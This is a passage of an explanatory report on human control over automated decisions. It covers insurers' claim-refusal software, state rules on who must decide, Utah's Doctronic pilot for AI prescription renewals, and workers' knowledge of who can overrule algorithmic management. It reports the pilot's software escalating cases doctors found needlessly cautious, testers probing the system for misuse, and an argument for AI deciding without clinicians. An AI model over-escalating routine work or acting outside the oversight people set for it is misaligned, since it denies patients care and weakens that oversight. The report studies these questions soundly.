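The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it does not show which change caused it, because the company brought in a new contractor, new reviewers and new software at about the same time.

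The 90% reversal rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal and the rate excludes refusals that nobody challenged. HEALTH CARE un-covered cites federal figures in which patients won about 95% of appeals over nursing-facility stays, and 97% where naviHealth had handled the request. The small difference suggests that refusals of these stays are often wrong with or without nH Predict.

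Optum rejects the allegations. A spokesperson told Becker's, "Medical necessity determinations are made by qualified physicians following CMS guidance ..." (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). CMS, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that runs Medicare.

UnitedHealth denied liability in its answer of 4 September 2026 and noted that the court had not certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to request certification and a trial-ready date of December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others, so the trial may be later (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026).

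Neither lawsuit names a medical director as a defendant, whereas a doctor who treats patients can face a malpractice claim. If UnitedHealth loses, the damages may also depend little on the care patients missed, because the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance.

### What a reviewer can do in 72 seconds

A medical director who reviews 400 files in an eight-hour day without breaks has 72 seconds for each, sixty times the average reported at Cigna. How much control this time gives her depends on how well her situation meets Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight.

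The doctor has causal power if she can approve a request with one click. But if refusing took one click and approving required a four-minute written justification, each approval would use up the time for more than three files. She would soon learn to save approvals for the most obvious mistakes.

Epistemic access, or knowing enough to recognise a mistake, depends on the case. At 250 words a minute, the reviewing doctor can read 300 words in 72 seconds. That might be enough for van Terheyden's blood test if the screen showed his symptoms and his doctor's reason for ordering it. For someone recovering from a broken leg, 300 words would not cover even a few days of nursing notes and therapy reports.

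A doctor reviewing files may have full control of her attention at nine in the morning and little by the 350th file. Her intentions depend less on the time per file than on what her employer rewards. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica, and a doctor who knows her speed is measured has a reason not to open the file.

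Seventy-two seconds per file is enough to give the doctor causal power, but it meets the other conditions only in simple cases and under a sensible employer. If 360 files were clear enough to settle in 30 seconds each, she could spend seven and a half minutes on each of the other 40. This works if the easy files are approvals, but software could approve those without her. If every file in her queue is a possible refusal, she has to read all of them properly.

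### Whom the new rules name as the decider

California, Arizona and the federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans all require a qualified person to make or review a refusal on medical grounds. California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025, and Arizona's HB 2175 since July 2026. CMS tightened the Medicare Advantage rules from January 2024.

| | Who decides on a refusal | What that person must consider | What the patient learns |
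|---|---|---|---|
| California | A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue | The treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history and individual circumstances | The clinical reasons, but not necessarily that software played a part |
| Arizona | The insurer's medical director | The individual case, using independent medical judgement and not relying solely on another source's recommendation | No new right to know about software |
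| Medicare Advantage | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review it | Medical history, doctors' recommendations and clinical notes | For a nursing-facility stay, that coverage is ending; a detailed explanation only after an appeal |

California's SB 1120 is the most specific about software. It bars an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and from basing its output solely on data about groups of patients. Cigna's argument that PxDx is not an algorithm would be little help there, because a computerised list is still a software tool. Arizona's rule against relying solely on other recommendations has a similar effect, since it applies whether the recommendation comes from a list, a model or a nurse.

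CMS issued guidance in February 2024 that covers tools such as nH Predict. A plan may use software to help predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end coverage based on the prediction alone. The guidance does not prevent a plan from using the prediction to decide when to review a patient.

None of these rules sets a minimum time per file. A refusal made in 1.2 seconds could hardly comply with any of them, because nobody can consider a medical history that quickly. The doctor with 72 seconds is harder to judge. A regulator would have to check which records she opened and whether she ever disagreed with the software. The Amsterdam appeal judges asked Uber for similar evidence.

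The state laws also leave out many patients. Federal law displaces most state rules for Medicare Advantage, as Judge Tunheim's ruling shows, so SB 1120 would not have protected Lokken even if he had lived in California. Federal law also largely shields employers from state rules if they pay their staff's medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to administer the plan. An employee with Cigna's name on her card may therefore not know which rules apply to her.

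The federal government is testing AI-assisted prior authorisation in traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorisation. The six-year pilot, WISeR, began in January 2026 in six states, including Arizona. Technology companies use AI to screen requests for selected services, such as implanted nerve stimulators and some knee operations, and a licensed clinician must make any decision against coverage. CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. The clinician therefore works for a company with a financial reason to want refusals, which puts the fourth condition, fitting intentions, at risk.

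### Refusals and appeals so far

The most widely quoted figures are older than all of these rules, so they cannot show whether the rules work. PBS News Hour cites federal data for 2021 in which patients appealed about 0.2% of more than 49 million refusals. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports 3.2 million refusals of prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage in 2023, of which patients appealed about 12%. The two rates cover different kinds of insurance decision, so neither represents the whole industry.

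In 2023, more than 80% of appeals succeeded, and insurers reversed roughly one refusal in ten. Some of the rest were surely correct, but nobody knows how many because no outsider reviewed them. If the new rules improve decisions, the share of successful appeals should fall. A fall would be a good sign only if patients kept appealing at the same rate, since it could also mean that people with strong cases had given up. By late 2026, Arizona's law had been in force for only a few months, which is too short for this comparison, especially since van Terheyden's appeal took about half a year.

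### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers have good reasons to use software. UnitedHealth points out that Congress designed Medicare Advantage partly to control costs, and that CMS accepts reviews of medical necessity as a way to reduce inappropriate care. Unnecessary tests and operations can harm patients, and everyone who pays premiums shares the expense. Muney says PxDx identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse, saved billions of dollars and avoided hiring many more medical directors.

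Most of these reasons support automatic approval better than automatic refusal. If software wrongly approves a $350 test, a company with millions of customers loses $350, whereas a wrong refusal leaves a single patient to find the money or spend months appealing. Medicare and the public insurance programme Medicaid take a middle course. ProPublica notes that they automatically block payment for wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to reject claims on medical grounds.

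Muney is right that real reviews are expensive. If each of the 400 files were a possible refusal and took ten minutes to review, the insurer would need more than eight doctors instead of one. Ten minutes of a doctor's time costs little compared with a hospital stay that costs thousands of dollars. But if a cheap test required a real review, the insurer might spend less by paying the bill, as Cigna did with the nerve test until it added the test to the list.

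## Utah's prescription renewals, decided without a clinician each time

Utah has agreed to a staged test in which the company Doctronic may eventually send renewed prescriptions to pharmacies under the name of a doctor who has not looked at them. At Cigna, by comparison, a doctor signed each refusal, whether or not she had opened the file. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal in the Utah pilot, according to Origo's Hungarian news report *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), although press reports often describe the pilot as AI prescribing without doctors.

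### What the state agreed to

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a state rule for one company. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic and the state's licensing division, published as the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Doctronic's software may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start a new medicine or change a dose. Federal law is a separate obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

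The original list has 192 drugs, including contraceptives, vitamins and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injectables. Some listed drugs still carry serious risks. The blood thinner apixaban, for example, can cause dangerous bleeding.

A renewal goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves her identity. The company must tell her that she is dealing with AI, how it will use her data and how to complain to the state.
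2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software compares it with Surescripts, a national prescription network.
3. The software asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, symptoms, recent changes in her health and any laboratory tests she should have had.
4. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends the renewal to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system.

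The software must pass the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, conflicting information or signs of a complication, or if the case is more complex than "predetermined safety thresholds" allow. The agreement does not define these thresholds. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point. But if the software cannot read the label or match the patient's name, she gets only an email address for technical support.

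### How many cases doctors check

Under the original agreement, doctors would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every decision afterwards. From then on, they would check 5–10% of renewals each month and review the cases passed to doctors each quarter.

The office has since tightened the first stage. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, doctors must now check 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. The agreement sorts the drugs into nine classes, so if these are the groups, doctors will check at least 2,250 renewals in advance. Under the earlier rule, 250 easy renewals of cholesterol pills could have ended the advance checks on blood thinners.

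Even so, 250 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. If doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. Monthly samples have a similar weakness. If the software handles 1,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous, doctors who check a random 10% have about a 41% chance of seeing at least one. They would probably notice the problem within half a year, but by then about 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal.

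### The first results

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its treatment plans matched doctors' plans 99.2% of the time. Utah officials say the study helped inform their decision, according to Medical Economics (2026). But urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug for another three months.

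In May 2026, the state published results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations, as TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The software passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered it too cautious in 31% of them.

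A second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases. This method favors the software, because getting a second opinion only after a disagreement can raise the acceptance rate but can't lower it. The test would be fairer if a second doctor also reviewed some of the accepted renewals.

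The second doctors agreed with the software in about two thirds of the disputed cases. If they were right, most of the first doctors' objections were mistaken. The objections could still benefit patients overall, since an unnecessary blood test usually does less harm than a dangerous renewal.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they relied on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a question it had failed to ask. The state has started an independent evaluation. After about three months, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents, although outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later stages.

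### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement makes Doctronic responsible for the system and leaves patients free to sue. It contains no insurance clause, but Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, according to Fortune (2026). The office now says companies in its pilots must carry such insurance or insure themselves.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, lists updated terms among the improvements to the pilot.

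Each renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name, which the office says makes a practitioner accountable for every order. But the licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor just for being the named prescriber if she has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's statement that licensing standards are "untouched". A patient could still try to sue her. Once the advance checks end, she would be accountable for a renewal she had no chance to stop, unless she helped write the protocol behind it.

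Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford and a member of the state's advisory group on healthcare AI, examined the contract in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she found it unclear how far Doctronic would be accountable for patient injuries. She also warned that companies may be able to change a system significantly after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

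### Where human authority sits

If the pilot reaches its later stages, people will still control the rules and can still stop the software.

| Decision | Who controls it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Which drugs to include | Doctronic proposes and the office approves, with advice from doctors and pharmacists | A drug that is safe for most patients can be wrong for one |
| When a doctor must take over | Doctronic, within the proposal the state approved | The agreement gives no figures |
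| When advance checks end | The office | The agreement lists measures, such as doctors' agreement with the software, but no required values |
| Whether the system is safe | The office, using monthly reports and audits | Doctronic reports only the harm it learns about |
| Whether to stop the pilot | The office or Doctronic, at any time and for any reason | The medical board can only advise |

The thresholds for approving renewals deserve the most attention because changing them could affect more patients than any single doctor's decision, and the agreement does not clearly require the state's approval for such a change. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. A change might show up afterwards in the monthly reports, which must include the numbers of accepted and refused requests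 and how often doctors agreed.

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, saying they had learned of it only after the system was live. The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because doctors were still approving every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first stage, but it did not answer the board's concerns about the later stages.

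The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital. It also set up a working group with the board. The initial term ended in October 2026. In late November the office still listed Doctronic among its refill pilots, but said it has to decide whether the pilot continues.

Utah has approved further pilots, including one that lets software from the company Nolla Health prescribe eight acne creams and gels to patients without an earlier prescription. Doctors check the first 100 patients in advance, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% of prescriptions each month. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before the launch and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. So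 the board has a say in this pilot, which it did not have when Doctronic started.

### The case for letting the software decide

If the aim is safety, evidence should determine what the human does. A JAMA essay of August 2026 argues that AI working alone may soon provide better care than doctors who use AI, and that keeping a human in the loop can make results worse, according to Advisory Board (2026). Some trials of doctors using AI are consistent with this argument. The essay's examples include managing chronic diseases (Medical Economics, 2026), which is close to what Doctronic does. On this view, the harm from delays is also a reason not to have a doctor approve each renewal.

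The software also has to be compared with how renewals work in practice. The office points out that a doctor covering for a colleague often approves a queue of requests with little individual review. Utah's pharmacists may already use the pharmacy's own records to give a patient an emergency refill without asking the prescriber.

A man in rural Utah who takes lisinopril for high blood pressure might find that his doctor has retired and that the first appointment with a new one is two months away. An emergency refill may cover 30 days. After that, he could go without the drug, or answer the software's questions and get his pills the same day. Lacking a doctor is common in Utah, where 22% of adults have no primary care provider, by one estimate the office cites.

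The office also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, in which he includes being unable to afford the medicine. Even if he is right, quicker renewals could prevent at most 37,500 of those deaths, and they would not help people who cannot afford the medicine. The case for easier access is strong for people like the man with lisinopril, but the pilot has not yet shown how many such people there are.

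### What doctors and pharmacists object to

The licensing board argues that every refill needs a clinical reassessment, because without one a patient can stay on an unsuitable drug for years. The office replies that many ordinary renewals don't include one either. But it concedes that missing health records matter most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

It also says that the list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is not quite convincing, because the list includes metformin and levothyroxine, and the office's own memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and thyroid tests as useful information for renewals. Still, the office recommended access to health records or a free video visit rather than requiring one of them. For blood thinners it proposed stricter rules, including questions about bleeding, current laboratory values and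 a visit to a doctor after about 90 days.

Drug Topics (2026) quotes a simpler objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril and the software cannot. A doctor who reviews the software's notes cannot measure it either. Requiring a recent reading before renewal would help whether a doctor or the software decides.

Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, worries about patients who mention a headache or a rash. He says in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a clinician would consider whether the drug caused the symptom. The software asks about side effects, but the pilot's agreement rates cannot show whether it recognises the important ones. The state would need to follow patients after their renewals to find out.

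John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association (AMA), warned in Fortune that even a small error rate causes real harm across many patients. Doctors' errors also add up, but software can repeat the same mistake with every similar patient until somebody notices. A single correction can then protect all of them.

### The American Medical Association's conditions

American Medical Association Policy H-480.939 would base oversight of medical AI on its risks and benefits, considering factors such as intended use, evidence of safety and efficacy, level of automation, transparency and conditions of deployment. In Utah, this approach would justify different rules for vitamin D and apixaban, and for patients whose records the software can access and those whose records it cannot. It would also count against relying on urgent-care cases as evidence for renewals.

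In June 2026 the AMA's delegates added a firmer limit. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* describes AI as an assistive tool, "not an autonomous decision-maker", and calls accountability and physician oversight essential whenever AI is used in patient care. In a framework published in August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society wrote that individual tasks will change but that doctors' responsibilities, including clinical judgement and stewardship of AI, remain stable. Whyte said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "physicians have to be in the loop".

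These positions conflict. If oversight depends on evidence, good enough results could justify ending the advance checks for a low-risk drug, but no result could justify it if AI must never decide by itself. The AMA could reconcile them by counting doctors who write the protocol and audit the outcomes as physician oversight. Whyte's example of a patient with chest pain in an emergency department suggests he means more direct oversight, though that case is much harder than renewing a vitamin prescription.

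### Control over the rules or over each case

Utah's officials are in command of the pilot in that they can change its terms or end it. Does that satisfy the human-in-control principle, or must a person control each renewal?

In the pilot, the software passes doubtful cases to a doctor. A wrong renewal can injure the patient, unlike an insurer's wrong approval, and a patient who got the renewal she wanted is unlikely to ask for a human review. The people who set the rules therefore have to look for wrong renewals themselves.

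The state will find some problems too late. Suppose a man renewing his lisinopril prescription has developed kidney disease since the last one and does not mention it. The state could start requiring a kidney test the next month, but he would already have taken the pills. A doctor with his records might have stopped the renewal, but one approving a queue of requests from the software's notes probably would not have, even though she formally controlled the decision.

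For low-risk drugs, control over the rules seems sufficient if the state approves changes to the thresholds and checks what happens to patients. For a drug like apixaban, someone should also review each patient's case and recent test results.

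## Why workers often do not know who has control

Patients in the Utah pilot are told at the start that they are dealing with AI, and they can ask for a doctor. Many employees do not know that software plays a part in decisions about them, and others know about the software but not who could overrule it. The shop assistant may have heard from colleagues that "the system" makes the rosters without learning that a planner at head office can change them. Researchers have measured whether workers know about the software much better than whether they know who could overrule it.

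### What the surveys measured

UNI Europa, a federation of service workers' unions, announced that 34% of the workers in its survey did not know whether their employer used algorithmic management. The full report, *Algorithmic Management* (Holubová, 2022), gives an average of 32% who were "not aware" across 11 kinds of tool, such as software that screens CVs or plans shifts. On average, 34% thought their employer used the tool and 34% thought it did not. For shift planning, 29% were not aware. Some who chose this answer may have meant "no", because it read "I am not aware of such a tool being used".

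The survey ran in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Of the 1,395 respondents, 62% worked in Italy, Austria or Switzerland, and 94% belonged to a union. About half of the union members represented their union in some role. The respondents were probably better informed than most employees, so the problem may be more common among other workers.

In March 2026, Turkey's United Metalworkers' Union opened an online survey that 665 workers in 109 unionised workplaces completed. *Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry* (Öngel, 2026) reports that 33% did not know whether they had a performance score. Of the 158 who knew they had one, 21% could not say whether it affected their pay or job. When asked whether they knew "exactly" how such systems arrive at a decision, 56% said they did not and 26% said they did, though some of the 56% may have had a fairly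 good idea. The participants were volunteers, so they may not be typical of the industry.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States for *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* Among those who used algorithmic management, 28% had seen unclear accountability for wrong decisions, which was their most common concern. This finding comes closest to the question of who has control, but it concerns who answers for a mistake rather than who can overrule the system. Workers may also see the matter differently from their managers.

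The three surveys measure whether workers know about a system, whether they understand it, and whether managers know who is accountable. None reports the share of workers who know who has final authority. But a metalworker who does not know she has a score is unlikely to know who could correct it.

### Employers do not tell workers about the system

The simplest reason is that some employers do not tell workers when they introduce AI tools. In Holubová's survey, 42% of respondents said their employer had never told them about AI tools before introducing them, and 53% said it had never asked for their consent. Some of these employers may not have introduced any such tools in the three years the question covered, so the figures probably overstate how often employers introduced them without notice or consent.

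Among the Turkish metalworkers, 23% did not know which data the systems collected or said that nobody had explained it clearly. Workers in the same factory, and even in the same job, gave different answers about which systems monitored them. Öngel points out that the answers differ partly because workers interpret the systems differently. One worker may see a turnstile as a door and another may see it as surveillance.

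*Computer in command* (Jensen and Nørgaard, 2024) reports similar evidence from a survey of more than 6,000 union members in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. In Finland, fewer than half were satisfied with their employer's communication or felt able to influence decisions about the use of algorithms. The new notice duties in the EU and California should help with this first cause once they apply.

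### Notices mention a tool but no person

An employee can receive a notice about the software and still not know whom to ask for a different decision. The AI Act does not require employers to say who can override a system. California's notice must include a human contact but does not have to identify the reviewer.

Union contracts can also leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) lists six kinds of provision. Employers may have to announce monitoring tools, explain how they will use the data, limit what they collect, give workers access to their data, let them correct it, or let them dispute decisions based on it. The right to dispute a decision is the most useful of these for someone who wants a different result, but a worker can have that right without knowing who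 settles the dispute.

The global union federation Public Services International (2025) suggests contract wording that would require management to tell workers which developers and suppliers can access their personal data. This would help workers find out where their data went, but not who controls decisions about their work.

These examples show what rules and model clauses leave out. They do not show how many employers name a person anyway.

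### Supplier, head office and manager each control a part

Even a willing employer may find it difficult to name one person who has control. The supplier, head office and the planner each control part of the decision about the shop assistant's Saturday, and her line manager can only pass on the request. If she complains, each can truthfully say that somebody else made part of the decision. Some American nurses had the same problem when they looked for someone who could override their schedule.

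BAuA's survey of German employees suggests that software often adds a source of instructions without removing the old one. In 2019, the researchers asked more than 8,000 people by telephone how often technology gave them instructions, for example about the next work step. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always), the average was 2.28 for information and communication technology (ICT) and 2.24 for machines, which Niehaus and colleagues describe as between "rarely" and "sometimes". Software therefore did not direct most people's work most of the time. Instructions from ICT were more common for employees without a qualification (2.57) than for graduates (2.11).

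These averages qualify Niehaus and colleagues' conclusion that technology often makes the decisions and people carry them out. But employees who received more instructions from technology reported less freedom to organise their work and choose their pace. The researchers infer that control by technology does not simply replace control by superiors, and may add to it. A picker may then get instructions from both a supervisor and a handheld computer, with no rule for which to follow if they conflict. The survey was not specifically about AI and did not cover who wrote the instructions, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

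### Managers cannot follow the system's logic

A worker who does not understand a decision will usually ask her manager first. But 27% of the managers in the OECD survey who used these tools said they could not easily follow the logic of the outputs. Such a manager may not know whether a refusal came from the forecast, a company rule or a data error, and so may be unable to tell the worker who could change it.

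In the same survey, 60% of managers also said the tools improved their decisions by giving them more information, speed and autonomy. This is compatible with the complaint about logic, because a sales forecast can be useful to someone who cannot explain it. But when the forecast is wrong, a manager who has the power to override it but cannot tell when she should will probably follow it, and her staff will reasonably conclude that she has no say.

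### AI as assistant, arbiter and manager

Who seems to be in control also depends on what the organisation uses the system for. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers at their workplaces for *From Tool to Agent* and found three roles for AI.

| Role of the AI | Who took part | What the AI did | What was left to the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Six doctors | Suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies | To decide, and to answer for the decision |
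| Arbiter | Five bank employees | Approved or refused loans | To explain the result to the customer |
| Manager | Five people in recruitment, marketing, supply chains and chain stores or restaurants | Assigned work or recommended the expected course | To follow it, or to justify departing from it |

Control was fairly clear in the assistant role. One radiologist said, "We make the final call." He wanted the software to warn him when a scan differed from its training scans, so he would know when to distrust the software.

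The bank employees had the opposite problem, because customers held them responsible for decisions they had not made and could not change. One loan officer saw two similar customers get different answers and could only tell the one who had been turned down, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." Two branch managers thought it mattered when a bankruptcy had followed medical bills or a natural disaster, but the system gave them little opportunity to record an exception or change the recommendation.

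Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", where the worker remains accountable after authority has moved to the AI. The bank employees' experience fits the claim about accountability well. The claim that authority has moved holds only in the sense Lee and colleagues give the word, where authority belongs to whoever issues the decision. Final authority, meaning the power to overrule the system, cannot lie with the software. Somebody at the bank presumably approved the lending criteria and could change them, even if nobody the customer can reach can make an exception. Describing the system as the decision-maker makes it harder to find out who that person is.

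Where AI acted as a manager, people were present but did not necessarily have the power to overrule it. A crew member at a chain said that someone came in once a week to check whether staff were following the system. An employee could easily mistake this visitor, whose job was to enforce the schedule, for the person in charge. Another crew member wondered why one colleague always worked at the bar and suspected that the system was rewarding speed. To find out, he would need someone who knew how the system allocated work over several months, not just an explanation of a single shift.

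The study matches each role to one sector because Lee and colleagues chose the three sectors for contrast. It does not show that AI is always an assistant in health care. A nurse may use AI as an assistant when she reads an alert and be managed by it when she gets her roster. Sixteen interviews also cannot show how common each role is.

### Whose decision does the manager say it was?

Managers can add to the confusion by telling workers that "the computer decided." This avoids an argument and perhaps some of the blame. The manager may in fact have no say, like the bank employee who told researchers that the system, not she, approved or refused each loan. Either way, the worker does not learn who set the rules or who can make an exception. Tea Jarc, a union official, told Euronews (2025) that companies "cannot hide" management decisions behind algorithms.

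Other managers present the output as their own decision. The recruiting director in Lee and colleagues' study said his team usually went along with the AI's recommendation unless someone had a very strong reason to object. Once the recommendation appeared, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A candidate rejected by such a team would have no reason to suspect that software had suggested the rejection. The director could present the decision as his own without being dishonest, since he could have rejected the recommendation and may agree with it.

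The evidence for this cause is the thinnest. In the interviews, some employees describe outputs as the system's decisions, and the recruiting case shows how a team could start to treat an output as its own decision. None of the surveys reports how often managers do either when speaking to their staff.

### Does it help to tell workers?

A notice lets a worker ask questions, but it does not necessarily make her working life easier. In the Turkish survey, workers who strongly agreed that they knew how the systems reached decisions averaged 3.23 out of 5 on a scale of pressure and lost autonomy, compared with 2.04 for those who strongly disagreed. Öngel thinks knowledge makes the pressure visible, but he accepts that the cause may run the other way, because workers under pressure have more reason to find out what is measuring them. In his view, workers need transparency because they cannot object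 to a criterion they do not know.

Jensen and Nørgaard found that in Nordic workplaces where workers had a lot of influence and management decisions were transparent, algorithmic management was not associated with lower job satisfaction, less sense of autonomy or less trust. These results may be more favourable than the Turkish ones because the two surveys measured different things. A Turkish worker who understood her score could still be powerless to change it, whereas the Nordic workers in this finding had influence as well as transparency. Both surveys show only associations, so the better outcomes might come from good management in general rather than from better communication.

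The evidence supports notice duties as a first step. It gives little reason to expect that a notice alone will lead to better decisions.

### A named decider

Naming the person who can overrule the system would directly address the second kind of ignorance. It would also take little staff time. Suppose the software refuses 200 shift requests in a week and ten employees ask for a review. If the planner spends 15 minutes on each review, the total is two and a half hours.

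Naming a responsible person helps little unless that person can change the result. The bank customers in Lee and colleagues' study already had a person to talk to, and it did not help them. The employer could also use the named person to absorb complaints, which would turn her into another "moral crumple zone". She needs the authority to make exceptions, time to consider them and protection from reprisals for making them.

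Exceptions can also affect other people. A supply chain analyst in the same study complained that when colleagues ignore the system, "it breaks everything for everyone else". If the shop assistant gets Saturday off, somebody may have to cover for her. These effects are a good reason to give the power to make exceptions to a planner who can see the whole roster, but they only weakly support giving it to nobody.

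No survey or experiment described here tests whether naming the person who decides gets mistakes corrected. A retail chain could test this by putting that person's name on refusal notices in a randomly chosen half of its shops. It could then compare the two halves by how many employees ask for a review, how many refusals the planners change and how many shifts end up understaffed.

### Works councils and union contracts

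A works council, an elected body that represents a company's employees, can ask questions that one employee might not dare to ask, and can do so before the employer buys the software. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports an experiment with workers at three German manufacturers. Milanez varied a simulated algorithmic management system and had workers, managers and works councils discuss it. They agreed on a design that they judged would keep productivity up and improve job quality. Milanez says further research should include more participants, sectors and countries. The experiment also did not address how to correct a particular decision.

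Works councils depend on what the employer tells them. One respondent in Holubová's survey wrote that when the works council asked, management said it had nothing that monitored employees, and the respondent wondered whether this was credible. Another got some information through personal contacts after an official request failed. Euronews reports that unions lack the money to hire experts on algorithms, so they may struggle to check the answers they get. Some consultations also leave out ordinary workers. TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a statement by the unions' advisory committee at the OECD, notes that 63% of firms in the OECD survey claim to consult workers but mainly consult managers.

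Holubová describes an agreement for Danish savings banks that requires management to provide a written statement of a new technology's purpose, functions and likely effects on staff. The agreement also gives employees a say in how the bank introduces the technology into their own work. The written statement would be a natural place to name the person who can overrule the system.

The best evidence on contracts comes from a YouGov survey of 1,634 US union members, conducted in January and February 2025 and published by Equitable Growth in March 2026. Of these members, 38% reported at least one contract provision on automated management or surveillance, and another 42% did not know whether their contract had one. The most common provision, advance notice of new tools, covered 23%. Members reported provisions in 51% of contracts from 2021 or earlier but only 36% of those from 2024 or 2025, which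 suggests that unions are not steadily catching up with the technology.

Members who reported a contract provision were more likely to say they understood how tracking tools affected their job and had meaningful input into technology at work. But about a quarter of all members understood the tools and still had no such input. A right to dispute decisions, the provision closest to human review, was associated with better understanding but not with a greater sense of influence. Equitable Growth warns that these links do not prove cause and effect. Members who are interested in technology may be more likely both to read their contract and to learn about the tools.

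Employers would prefer more flexibility. BusinessEurope (2023) asked the European Commission to let companies develop their own approaches, and suggested discussing a code of ethical principles with the social partners. It argued that uncertainty about regulation discourages firms from adopting AI. Such a code could well include a requirement to name a decider, and a small shop might find it easier to follow than a detailed law. But BusinessEurope and the unions left this requirement out of their 2020 agreement. If a contract or law required a name, the shop assistant could insist on knowing who decides.

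### A sample notice

The notice below, which uses invented names, is for the shop assistant who wants to move her Saturday shift. An employer should use such a notice only if the people named in it have the powers it describes and enough time to use them.

> You asked to move your shift from Saturday 14 November to Tuesday 17 November. Our scheduling software refused the request because it forecasts that the shop will need six people on Saturday, and the change would leave five. No person has looked at your request yet. Priya Nair, the planner at head office, can approve it without asking anyone's permission, as can Tom Ellis when she is away. Your line manager cannot change the roster but can support your request. Priya can see the forecast, the full roster and any reasons you give her. She has 15 minutes for each request and can phone you or your line manager. If you write to her by Wednesday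 4 November, she will reply by Friday 6 November. The company is responsible for the decision, and Priya will give you her reasons in writing. If you disagree, you can tell Helen Marsh, the personnel director, by Monday 9 November. She takes no part in the first decision and can change it. She will reply by Wednesday 11 November, before your shift. Karl Brandt, the operations director, sets the minimum staffing level and answers complaints about it. The software used past sales, the current roster and your contracted hours, but not your sickness record or performance scores. The supplier designed the forecast but does not decide on requests. You can ask Priya for a copy of your data, and you can involve your union representative at any point. We will not treat you less favourably for asking for a review.
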